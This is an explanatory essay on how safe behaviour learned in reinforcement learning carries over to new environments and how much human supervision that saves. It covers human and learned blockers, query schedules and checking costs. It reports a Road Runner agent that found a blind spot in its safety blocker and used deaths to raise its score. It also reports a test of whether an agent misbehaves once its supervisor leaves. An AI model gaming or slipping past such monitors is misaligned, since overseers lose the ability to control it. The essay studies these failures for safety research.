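# Generalisation of learned safe behaviour to new environments, and the human supervision it can save in reinforcement learning

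## What does it mean for safe behaviour to carry over to a new environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. Researchers have used it to teach programs to play games, hold dialogues and control robots. The agent makes mistakes while it learns. A person can prevent the dangerous ones, but this takes time, and the person may have to start again if the agent moves to an unfamiliar environment. Safe behaviour carries over, or generalises, when the person does not have to start again because the agent avoids in new environments, without training there, what it learned to avoid in earlier ones.

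*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) presents an algorithm for learning from a human teacher. It gives the example of a manufacturer that teaches its household robots in many environments, both simulated and real, so that customers have little left to teach. Suppose the manufacturer has used several hundred rooms and now sells the robot into homes that nobody at the company has seen.

### Learning by trial and error

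At every step the robot is in some state, which includes where it stands, what its gripper holds and where the cat is. The robot takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number. The dynamics of the environment determine which new state follows from which action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as clearing the table once, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected during it. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In many versions a reward at step t counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one.

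In this scheme the agent isn't told beforehand which actions are bad, so it learns that water is deadly by falling in. Frye and Feige counted how often this happens in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent earned +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into the water, which also ended the episode. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell in about 2,300 times before it learned the best route, averaged over 1,000 training runs. In a simulator, these falls only take some computing time. A robot in a real house cannot learn about staircases or toddlers this way, because its mistakes could damage it or injure someone.

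### What a person can contribute

A person can watch the agent and intervene, stopping or replacing an action before it does harm. This protects the agent during training, but somebody has to be there at every step.

A person can also state preferences between short clips that the agent has recorded of its own behaviour, picking the better of two. This takes less time because the person sees only a selection of the behaviour. But the feedback comes after the event, so it can't prevent the damage a clip shows, such as a robot knocking over a lamp and breaking it.

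The third form is demonstration, in which a person does the task and the agent learns to imitate them. Demonstrations help most when nobody has written down the safety rules. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) addresses this case. Robot makers rely heavily on demonstrations. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a robot controller to predict a demonstrator's action from camera images and an instruction. They used about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in real homes, and much more from other robots and the web. The robot then cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. This is close to the household example, but it is evidence about skill rather than safety, since a robot can get all the dishes into the sink and still leave a knife where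 a child can reach it.

Much of the research on human input involves no human participants. Frye and Feige, for example, used a program in place of a human teacher, and it answered the agent's queries perfectly. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* reports no known public collection of human demonstrations for Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of test tasks. Figures for "human effort" are therefore often counts of a program's answers, and real people are slower and make mistakes.

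### Safety as a limit on cost

The usual way to write safety into the problem is to keep it out of the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard form. Alongside the reward R the environment gives a second signal, the cost C, which might be 1 whenever the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for a policy that

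maximises E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over episodes, and d is a limit that the designer picks. A common method puts a price λ on cost and trains the agent on R − λC. Whenever the measured cost is above d the price rises, and whenever it is below d the price falls, though never under zero. The price therefore depends entirely on the accidents that happen in the training environments. Nothing in the procedure refers to any other place, which is why Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such guarantees as tied to the training distribution.

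A second weakness is that the limit applies to an average. The guarantee is therefore only statistical, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, and individual violations remain allowed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained simulated racing cars with a cost of 1 for every step in contact with a barrier and a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A car that touched nothing in nine episodes and scraped along a barrier for 250 steps in the tenth would meet that limit exactly, even though Tetteh and Fleming count any episode with a cost above 100 as a catastrophe.

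For a household robot, the average is the wrong standard for the worst outcomes. To a human supervisor, a catastrophe is something unacceptable at any time, including during training. Designers can express this as a limit on the cost of every single step. Kushwaha and colleagues note that learning under such hard limits is difficult, and that designers often enforce them with a separate filter that checks actions.

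### Training environments and new ones

Researchers test whether an image classifier generalises by giving it pictures it did not see in training. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) apply the same kind of test to whole environments in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They generated small gridworlds, each with one goal and one cell of lava, trained the agent on some of them and tested it on others, with no learning during the test. Procgen, a popular suite of computer-generated games, similarly uses 200 levels for training and the full range for testing.

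Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap as the expected return in the training environments minus the expected return in the test environments. A safety generalisation gap can be defined similarly, as the expected cost or rate of catastrophes in the test environments minus that in the training environments, so a positive gap means the policy is less safe in the test environments. Kwon and colleagues use the phrase for policies that kept within their safety limits on the simulated diabetes patients used in training but broke them on new patients.

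The gap alone can mislead, so it has to be reported with the rate of catastrophes in the new environments. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere. Likewise, a robot that was equally dangerous everywhere would have no safety gap. The split between training and test scenarios can also fail unnoticed. Tetteh and Fleming found that the driving simulator MetaDrive, on its default settings, mapped their test scenarios back onto training scenarios. Until they changed the setting, every method showed a catastrophe rate of about 40%, and the comparison between methods was meaningless.

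The difficulty of the test depends on how the two sets of environments differ. They can differ in four ways, and a real home will often differ in several at once.

The mildest change is usually in the layout, as when the same sofa stands against a different wall. Kenton and colleagues studied only this case, keeping the rewards and dynamics fixed and changing the starting arrangement. Even these mild changes vary in difficulty. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats tests on new target speeds from the training range as easier than tests in which obstacles and goals, always near the centre in training, are placed farther out.

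The dynamics can also change. The kitchen floor is more slippery than any in the training rooms, so a turn that was safe in training now ends in a fall. Kwon and colleagues study a medical version of this, in which people respond differently to insulin and the agent cannot observe the traits that cause these differences.

A new environment may also contain new kinds of danger. If no training room had a gas hob, the robot learned nothing about gas hobs, and it is not obvious what it could carry over beyond some general caution. Kenton and colleagues deliberately exclude this case and ask only whether an agent can avoid kinds of danger it has already encountered. Finally, the task may change. If the owner asks the robot to do the ironing, it is rewarded for something different and also has to work close to a hot iron.

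Researchers have not studied these changes equally. Kirk and colleagues listed 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation and sorted them by what varies. The starting state varies in 42, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. They attribute this partly to convenience, because moving or recolouring objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Their scheme has no separate category for new kinds of danger. I expect to find the most evidence where the environment changes least.

 

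### With no further teaching, or with a little

A zero-shot test allows no training in the new environment and no data from it. The alternative is to let the owner or maker train the robot further in the new environment and measure how much training it needs. Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot test for two reasons related to safety. Even a robot that keeps learning must behave acceptably when it is first deployed. And where inspectors have to check a policy before use, they must check it again after every update. A policy with a memory can adapt to its surroundings within a single episode and still count as zero-shot.

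Home robots currently on sale use the second approach. 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025 at $20,000. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) says that the owner can book a company expert to guide the robot through any chore it does not know, and that the robot learns from the session. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) adds that NEO still needs help. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO does only basic chores alone, while an employee in a virtual-reality headset steers it through the rest, and each session should reduce the help it needs next time.

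Transfer could save human time here in two ways. If what the robot learned in the maker's rooms holds in the customer's kitchen, the expert has less to teach it in each home, and the owner can spend less time watching it. An owner gives a lesson once or a few times but watches the robot every day it works, so over a year, less watching could easily save more time than fewer lessons.

Saving watching is also harder than saving lessons, because the robot must behave safely in the new home and somebody must have good reason to believe that it will before seeing it there. A robot that is safe in 99 homes out of 100 needs no more lessons in those 99, but if nobody can tell which home is the exception, all 100 owners have to watch it. A robot that calls for help when it is unsure could relieve them, provided it does not call too often, since each false alarm also takes up somebody's time.

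### Failing safely

A robot that stops in the middle of the kitchen and does nothing has failed, but it has not hurt anyone. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction when they test agents in unfamiliar gridworlds. They count running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into lava as a catastrophe, and they report the two rates separately.

Average reward alone is not enough to judge safety in their gridworld. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for lava and 0 for running out of time. An agent that reaches the goal in half of its episodes and dies in the other half therefore averages zero, the same as an agent that never moves.

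The opposite mistake is to look at safety alone. On new race tracks, Tetteh and Fleming's comparison method, a standard algorithm that penalises unsafe behaviour, had catastrophes in 2% of episodes, against 8% for their own method. But its cars had barely moved, which they call degenerate safety. The 2% also comes from just two training runs, so the difference could be chance. The same problem can arise with a home robot such as NEO. SMARTmania reports that owners can mark rooms it must not enter, and a robot barred from the bathroom won't break anything there but won't clean it either.

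Stopping is not always safe either. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil makes things worse, and a program that advises a diabetic cannot just stop giving advice when blood sugar drops. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the safety filter responds to a reading below 60 mg/dL by ordering emergency carbohydrates and blocking insulin. The safe way to fail also depends on the environment, and a robot may have to learn it.

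## How much human time does safe training take, and when would transfer reduce it?

How much human time transfer saves depends on how much supervision is needed without it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Trial without Error* for agents learning to play Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the agents play and stopped every action they considered catastrophic, so that an agent could learn a game without causing a single catastrophe.

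### From a person to a blocker

In this scheme, the person checks each action before it reaches the game. The person sees the current state s and the agent's proposed action a, and lets harmless actions through. If the action looks catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The agent therefore learns that the action was bad without the bad outcome happening.

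Meanwhile the computer stored every pair (s, a) with a label for whether the person blocked it. After 4.5 hours Saunders and colleagues paused the game and trained an image classifier, called the blocker, on this record to predict the person's decisions. The blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The game also returned to its normal speed, since the researchers had slowed it only so that a human could keep up.

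A blocker exists only to prevent catastrophes, so letting one through is worse than stopping a harmless action, which slows the agent's learning a little. The classifier gives each action a score, and the blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. The researchers therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, which stops far too many actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

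The blocker stays in place after the human stops supervising. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties but were no longer blocked once the human had left. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate for as long as training ran. In Pong, this happened because an agent that has avoided a mistake for a long time stops getting reminders of how bad it is, and forgets. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers switched learning off and made it always take its top-rated action.

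### Three games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused these catastrophes more than ten thousand times in each game.

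With the person and then the blocker in place, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because there are more ways to die, and partly because dying could raise the agent's score. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an unskilled agent earns more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker misjudged this position, presumably because it looks unlike the rest of the game, and the death rate climbed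 almost to that of an agent without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues needed only 20 minutes to correct wrong labels among the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training data, and retraining it reduced the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. But someone had to notice the problem, long after human supervision was supposed to have ended. The game had not changed, but an agent that is still learning keeps visiting new states, so a blocker can face a distribution shift even in its original environment.

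The scheme also works only if the danger can still be avoided at the last moment. A person watching Pong can push the paddle up just before it enters the forbidden strip. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried a version of the scheme on a simulated puck that had to stay out of a central area. It worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when the puck needed about a dozen steps to brake, because by the time the blocker intervened, no action could have kept the puck out. Their own method uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict several steps ahead and blocks the agent if the predicted path is unsafe.

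The Pong blocker, trained on one agent's mistakes, also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with other designs, and even to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. A researcher could therefore try several algorithms on the same game without labelling again. But all of these agents played the same game with the same forbidden strip, so the result doesn't show whether the blocker would transfer to new environments. Other researchers have since tested blockers in new environments.

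### Counting the hours

The human time C is the time t that a person needs per observation, multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are safe ones, and the blocker needs enough examples of danger to learn from. Let N be the number of catastrophic actions it has to see, and let ρ be the number of observations that go by for each of them. The person then has to look at ρ × N observations, which gives the formula in Saunders and colleagues:

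C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. The total human time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The formula counts all the time a person spends watching, and intervening takes up a tiny part of it. The person in Pong had to act on only 0.6% of observations but had to look at all of them. Newer results often count interventions instead of watching time. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to decide when a robot arm needs help and to supply most of that help itself. Over five real tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, against 54.03% for an earlier method that relies on an operator's corrections. A person still stands by to take over in an emergency, and the 0.77% does not include that time.

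Each of the three factors has a lower limit or a complication. People can't judge an observation in much less than 0.1 seconds. Xu and colleagues got close to that speed because their overseers only had to recognise an obstacle, but oversight still took around three hours for the easier tasks and five for a four-legged robot. At that speed, three hours is 108,000 judgements, more than five times as many as in Pong. N depends on how varied the dangers are. About 20,000 labelled frames were enough to learn one strip of the Pong screen, but a similar number left gaps in Road Runner.

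The factor ρ depends on the agent's behaviour, and successful teaching can increase it. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left. After the person had stopped it from shooting the left-hand barrier a few times, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went near the other two barriers, so the person had no examples to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

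Other games lack this shortcut. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a person a year or more. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of round-the-clock work.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, reduced the number of observations by having the person watch an agent that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They believe this gave the blocker a better spread of examples. In a small gridworld with water around the edge, 1,000 steps of human oversight produced a blocker that was right 89% of the time and missed no catastrophic actions in the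 test data. With an ordinary learner, 1,000 steps produced a blocker that was right 78% of the time and missed 4% of the catastrophic actions. After 2,000 steps it missed none but was right only 86% of the time, so planning with a model gave a slightly better blocker for half the human time. The model-based agent still had 22 catastrophes during training, even though its blocker missed none in the test data. Prakash and colleagues suggest reusing the blocker for new tasks, but only where the environment and the agent's dynamics stay the same, and they had not tried it.

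### Why a safer agent can cost more to supervise

Saunders and colleagues calculated that supervising an agent would not take a person much less work if the agent had already learned to be safe in a similar game.

Their Pong agent attempted catastrophes often at first. After about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose from 166 to around 100,000. An agent that already had this training would start with the high ρ. To collect the same 120 examples for a blocker that covers one strip of the screen, a person would have to watch for 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. This is about 110 days around the clock, or more than 330 eight-hour working days.

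An agent that learned caution in an old game may still need a blocker in a new one, because, as Saunders and colleagues argue, nobody can be certain that its caution will carry over perfectly. I think they are right, and this is the central difficulty with using transfer to save supervision. Earlier teaching removes the common mistakes, so those that remain are rare, and a person who waits for mistakes to happen has to wait longer for each one.

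The 110 days are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and they represent the human time needed to find errors rather than the harm the errors do. The experienced agent would attempt 120 catastrophes in that time, as many as the beginner attempts in an afternoon, so it is far safer by any ordinary standard. The figure also applies only if the new blocker is trained from scratch. If the old blocker works in the new game, or needs only a few extra examples, most of that human time is saved.

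Researchers can also make mistakes more frequent on purpose. Xu and colleagues hid the penalties from their agent during human oversight so that it would not learn to avoid the obstacles, and sometimes started it beside one. This keeps ρ low, but it works only for dangers that people have already thought of, and it is much easier to justify in a simulator than in a house. *Trial without Error* proposes something similar, an agent that explores aggressively and attempts many catastrophic actions early, while the person is still there to block them. Saunders and colleagues also point out that agents that learn faster can increase the human's hours, because they stop making instructive mistakes sooner.

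### When earlier teaching pays for itself

Whether transfer saves time overall depends on whether one counts the time spent on earlier tasks. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) describe one measure that includes this time and another that counts only the time spent on the new task. They consider the first more suitable when a human guides the agent from task to task, yet most of the methods they surveyed assumed such a human and left out the earlier time.

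For human supervision the full account is easy to write down. Let P be the hours spent on teaching before the agent goes anywhere new. Let c₀ be the hours each new environment would need without that teaching, and c₁ the hours it still needs with it. Finally, let v be the extra hours of checking in each new environment, beyond what an agent taught on the spot would need. Over n environments, supervision costs n × c₀ without the earlier teaching and P + n × (c₁ + v) with it. The two are equal when

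n = P / (c₀ − c₁ − v)

and the earlier teaching pays in any larger number of environments. If c₁ + v is as large as c₀, it never pays.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot manufacturer spends 2,000 hours teaching the robot in its own rooms. Each home then takes 20 hours of teaching instead of 100, a saving of 80 hours. Without any extra checking, the company recovers its 2,000 hours after 25 homes. If each home also needs 30 hours of checking, the company needs 40 homes. With 70 hours of checking it needs 200, and with 80 hours it never recovers the time. A company may therefore gain more from finding a faster way to check than from halving its initial teaching hours.

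People tend to leave v out because it is less visible than teaching. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that improve through practice, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can need fewer takeovers while total oversight goes up, because people spend more time on labelling, audits and maintaining the checks. They add that the time saved has to exceed the setup time before the task, the scene or the robot changes. If the manufacturer in the example replaces the gripper after 30 homes and has to teach the robot again, it has saved time overall in the version without extra checking, but lost time in the version with 30 hours of it.

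An owner gains from the first day as long as c₁ + v is below c₀, because the company has already spent its 2,000 hours.

### How much checking is enough

The size of v depends on how rare a failure has to be. If the robot fails in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that it gets through n independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p, provided p is small. So somebody who watches 3/p episodes and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications from their new operations.

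To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the owner has to watch 3,000 episodes, which takes 250 hours if each episode is a five-minute chore. The 30 hours of checking in the example cover only 360 chores and support a rate below one in 120. A robot that does ten chores a day could meet that standard and still have an accident every two weeks. The earlier teaching saves time only if extra checking stays under 80 hours, and checking within that limit could support a failure rate of about one in 320 at best, which is nowhere near good enough for catastrophes.

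Checking still takes much less human time than training a new blocker. In Pong, a person would need 300,000 observations without an attempted catastrophe to support a rate below one in 100,000. At 0.8 seconds each, this takes 67 hours instead of 110 days. But an agent would need a rate well below one in 100,000 to have a good chance of passing, because at exactly that rate it would fail 19 times out of 20. Neighbouring frames of a game are also nearly identical, so they hardly count as independent trials.

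Robot tests have the same problem. Luo and colleagues note that trials which share scenes or resets are less independent than the standard calculation assumes. Testing a robot on 3,000 chores in one kitchen gives good evidence about that kitchen but poor evidence about other homes. A manufacturer could instead test the robot in many homes and spread the hours across all its customers, which would move those hours from v to P. By the same rule, finding no danger in 300 randomly chosen homes would support the claim that the robot is dangerous in fewer than one home in 100. The manufacturer would have to test long enough in each home to tell whether the robot was dangerous there, and the claim would hold only for homes like those sampled.

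The rule also assumes that p stays the same, so the policy must not change after the test. The Road Runner agent was still learning when it found the corner of the screen, so its low death rate came from an earlier policy.

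## Do lessons given by a human teacher reduce the teaching needed in new environments?

In small gridworlds, earlier lessons reduce the teaching an agent needs in new environments. Frye and Feige taught an agent to move a box safely in up to 40 gridworlds, and it then needed fewer answers from its teacher in ten others. This is the most direct test of the idea, but the teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the new grids came from the same generator as the old ones. Whether a similar reduction would occur in a real setting, such as a customer's kitchen, depends largely on how their algorithm, PARENTING, decides when to ask the teacher.

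### When the agent asks for guidance

Before each step, the agent looks at the four cells next to it and counts how often it has already asked for guidance in surroundings that looked exactly the same. If it has asked f times, it pauses to ask again with probability

pᶠ

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. In new surroundings f is zero, so the agent always asks. After that it asks less and less. With p = 0.5, it asks on half of its visits after one query and on one visit in 32 after five, so ten queries about the same surroundings take about 1,000 visits on average. With p = 0.99, it still asks on 61% of visits after 49 queries.

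The schedule depends only on the number of questions, so an agent stops asking in particular surroundings just as quickly after five warnings about them as after five reassurances.

When the agent pauses, it draws two different actions from its policy and the teacher picks the better one. The teacher can also answer "either", or "neither" if both are too dangerous, in which case the agent draws again. For a real robot, Frye and Feige recommend offering actions that a person can understand, perhaps as a video forecast, instead of raw motor commands.

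The teacher, unlike a person who trains a blocker, looks only when the agent pauses. This takes much less time, but it relies on the agent to detect when a situation needs a human.

When the agent doesn't ask, it sometimes records a short clip of what it does. Some clips start with the action it rates highest and others with an alternative. Later it shows the teacher two clips that begin in the same state with different actions, and the teacher picks one.

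### What the agent does with the answers

The agent trains its policy directly on the answers, as a prediction of which action the teacher will prefer. For one pair of actions a₀ and a₁, the loss that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy

L = −μ₀ log[ π(a₀) / (π(a₀) + π(a₁)) ] − μ₁ log[ π(a₁) / (π(a₀) + π(a₁)) ]

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current state. If the teacher prefers a₀, then μ₀ is 1 and μ₁ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. When the answer concerns longer clips, only the first action of each clip enters the formula.

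Suppose the policy goes up with probability 0.2 and right, into the water, with probability 0.6, and the teacher prefers up. Up has 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% of the two actions' total probability, so the loss is −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39. Training shifts probability from right to up. Once up has 0.7 and right has 0.1, the loss is −log 0.875 ≈ 0.13.

Many other methods use such answers to learn a reward function first, and then train the agent to maximise it. Frye and Feige decided against this because the agent would keep trying dangerous actions while it searched for the highest reward. They also point out that preferences between clips of equal length don't determine the reward. Adding the same number to the reward of every step leaves all the comparisons unchanged, but it can change which behaviour is best. In their example, the agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for jamming a box in a corner. A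 short route that jams the box earns 0 in total, and a safe route two steps longer earns +1. If every step also costs 1, the short route earns −5 and the safe route −6, so the agent jams the box.

This ambiguity could be especially harmful in new environments, because whether the agent acts safely depends on the length of the detour. If every step reduces the reward by 0.3, a safe detour of two extra steps reduces it by 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 1 for jamming the box. A detour of four extra steps reduces it by 1.2, so the agent would jam the box instead. A learned reward could therefore produce safe behaviour in every training grid but unsafe behaviour in a new grid with a longer detour. Training the policy directly on the answers avoids this particular problem.

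The agent becomes short-sighted, however, because it does whatever the teacher likes one step at a time. Frye and Feige deal with this by showing the teacher longer clips as training goes on. They tested it in a garden where the agent waters dry plants and can also step into a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The teacher never prefers a clip with the bucket in it, so the agent has no reason to go there. The teacher's own routine watered about two plants per episode, while an ordinary learner watered more than five when the bucket was removed. After training on clips of one, two, three and four steps, the agent came close to the best possible result. This took 4,000 queries, 1,000 at each length.

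### Questions before and after the event

In the gridworld with water, Frye and Feige compared ordinary reinforcement learning with learning only from clips and with two versions of PARENTING. The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs, each ending when the agent had learned the best route.

| Method | Deaths | Queries before acting | Queries about clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
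| Learning from clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| PARENTING, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| PARENTING, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent that learned from clips and the cautious agent in the last row asked almost the same number of questions, but the first died 47 times and the second less than once. Asking before acting therefore greatly reduced deaths without requiring more questions. The less cautious version asked 18 fewer questions than the cautious one and died about 14 more times.

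Even the cautious version doesn't meet the standard of no catastrophes. It averaged 0.6 deaths, with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is too small for a few unlucky runs to account for the average. At least about a third of the runs must have included a death.

### Forty grids for teaching and ten for testing

The transfer experiment uses a different danger. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box aside, where it can still be moved back, or into a corner, where it stays for good. Pushing it into the corner represents irreversible damage, such as breaking a vase, and is also the fastest way to the goal in the original grid.

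Frye and Feige first trained the agent in mazes without a box, using ordinary reinforcement learning and no human input, so that the teacher wouldn't have to spend time on navigation. They then generated random grids, each with walls, one goal and one box that the agent had to move to get through. They threw out every grid that the maze-trained agent could already solve and kept 50. They used 40 of these for teaching and then the other ten for the test.

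One agent had no training before the ten test grids. Three others had trained in the mazes and then been taught in 0, 20 or 40 of the other grids. The researchers taught each agent in the ten test grids in rotation until it behaved optimally, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times for each agent. Maze training reduced the number of queries needed in the test grids, and agents that had already been taught in more grids needed fewer queries.

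Frye and Feige present the query counts as histograms and give no averages in their text. The counts cover only the ten test grids, not the 20 or 40 earlier grids in which the teacher also answered queries. The experiment therefore shows that earlier teaching reduces later teaching, but calculating when it reduces the total would also require the counts from the earlier grids.

The agent also received further teaching in the new grids, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. It went through all ten in rotation, so a lesson from the first could help in the second. Even the agent with no earlier teaching benefited from some transfer, so the comparison may understate how much a lesson helps. On the other hand, teaching stopped when the agent became optimal, which the computer could check exactly but a homeowner would have to judge by watching.

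The result is weaker evidence about safety than about teaching effort. Frye and Feige don't report how often the agents pushed the box into a corner while learning in the test grids. They appear to have used the default setting of p = 0.5, which led to 15 deaths in the water gridworld. An agent could need fewer queries in a new home and still break a vase before it has asked them all.

### Why the lessons carried over

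The design of the policy network is probably part of the explanation. The network has two parts, whose outputs Frye and Feige average. The local part receives only the four cells next to the agent, and the global part receives the whole grid. If the teacher steers the agent away from water on its left, the local part learns to avoid water on the left wherever the agent is, so the lesson also applies in every other grid.

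There aren't many such lessons to learn. In the box grids, each neighbouring cell can hold a wall, the box, the goal or nothing. With only one box and one goal, there are at most 128 different surroundings. By comparison, walls and free cells alone can fill a four-by-four area in 65,536 ways. Forty grids can cover many of the common surroundings, and a new grid mostly contains the same ones in a different arrangement.

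But the local part can't have learned the main lesson on its own, because it sees only the four cells next to the agent. Whether it is safe to push the box depends on what is behind it, two cells away from the agent. Pushing the box into a corner does permanent damage, while pushing it onto open floor may be harmless, and the four cells look identical in both cases.

The agent needs the global part to tell these cases apart. This part uses convolutional layers, which apply the same three-by-three-cell filters at every position in the grid, so a box next to a corner produces a similar signal wherever it stands. This could also explain why the lesson carried over. Frye and Feige didn't test the network with either part removed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

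The network also limits what can change between environments. It receives a separate map for each type of object, so it can't represent a type that the researchers didn't include when they built it. The number of layers depends on the size of the grid, so the agent can't simply move to a larger one. Of the four kinds of change a robot might meet in a new home, the experiment covers only a new layout.

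### Familiar surroundings with a new danger

The rule for asking, like the local part of the network, uses only the four neighbouring cells, so it misses dangers that depend on cells further away. Suppose an agent has asked ten times about surroundings in which the box is directly below it, and each time it was fine to push. In a new grid it meets the same surroundings, but with a corner behind the box. With p = 0.5, the probability that it asks is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With p = 0.99, the agent would be much safer after ten queries, but after 300 the probability falls to about 5%.

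More teaching makes this problem worse if the agent keeps its counts when it moves. Each earlier grid adds to f, so the agent taught the most is the least likely to ask about a danger that looks familiar. Frye and Feige don't say whether their agents kept the counts. If they did, some of the fall in guidance queries would have happened without any learning, although the agents still needed enough teaching to become optimal. Resetting the counts to zero would be safer, but the robot would then ask about ordinary bits of floor in every home.

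Another option is to let the agent look further. Twelve cells lie within two steps of it, including the one behind the box. If each cell is either a wall or free, four cells can form 16 patterns and twelve can form 4,096. An agent that used all twelve would detect more of the differences that matter. But far more of each new grid would be unfamiliar to it, so it would ask more questions, and fewer lessons would carry over, at least for the asking rule.

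Exact matches are useless in a house because no two camera images are the same. Frye and Feige suggest that a neural network could estimate how familiar a state is instead. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) uses this approach in a gridworld and five simplified Atari games, though another program gives the advice. One network is trained to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and its error shrinks for states that come up often. A large error therefore indicates a new state. This error replaces the count, but it could still be small for a dangerous state that resembles safe ones.

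In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot groups states with similar features and asks about a few states from every group in each round. It asks more about groups where the latest answers contradicted its predictions, even if the states look familiar, whereas PARENTING would ask less about familiar-looking states. The robot then trains a classifier on the answers to predict how harmful an action would be in states it never asked about.

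The form of the person's answers affects what that classifier learns. In one of Anand and Saisubramanian's examples, breaking a vase causes mild damage on a carpet and severe damage on a hard floor. If the person only approves or disapproves of actions, the robot treats both as severe. Rating the damage as well takes the person more work per answer but lets the robot learn the difference. The robot takes this extra work into account when it decides how to ask. Like Frye and Feige, though, Anand and Saisubramanian tested only in simulation and assumed that the human's answers were always accurate.

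### What happens when the supervisor leaves

Frye and Feige ran one test with no further teaching in the changed environment. A yellow cell offers a shortcut to the goal, and the agent loses 10 points for stepping on it, but only while a supervisor is present. Red bars at the sides of the grid show whether the supervisor is there. Without the supervisor there is no penalty, so an agent that learns from this reward has a strong incentive to start using the shortcut.

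A PARENTING agent gets no feedback while nobody is watching, so it doesn't learn that shortcuts go unpunished when it is unsupervised. The researchers taught it with 50 queries while the supervisor was present, and then removed the bars. In 100 repetitions it never took the shortcut. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 3% of training runs for this one grid. The agent took the best route in 96 runs and harmlessly ran into a wall in the other four.

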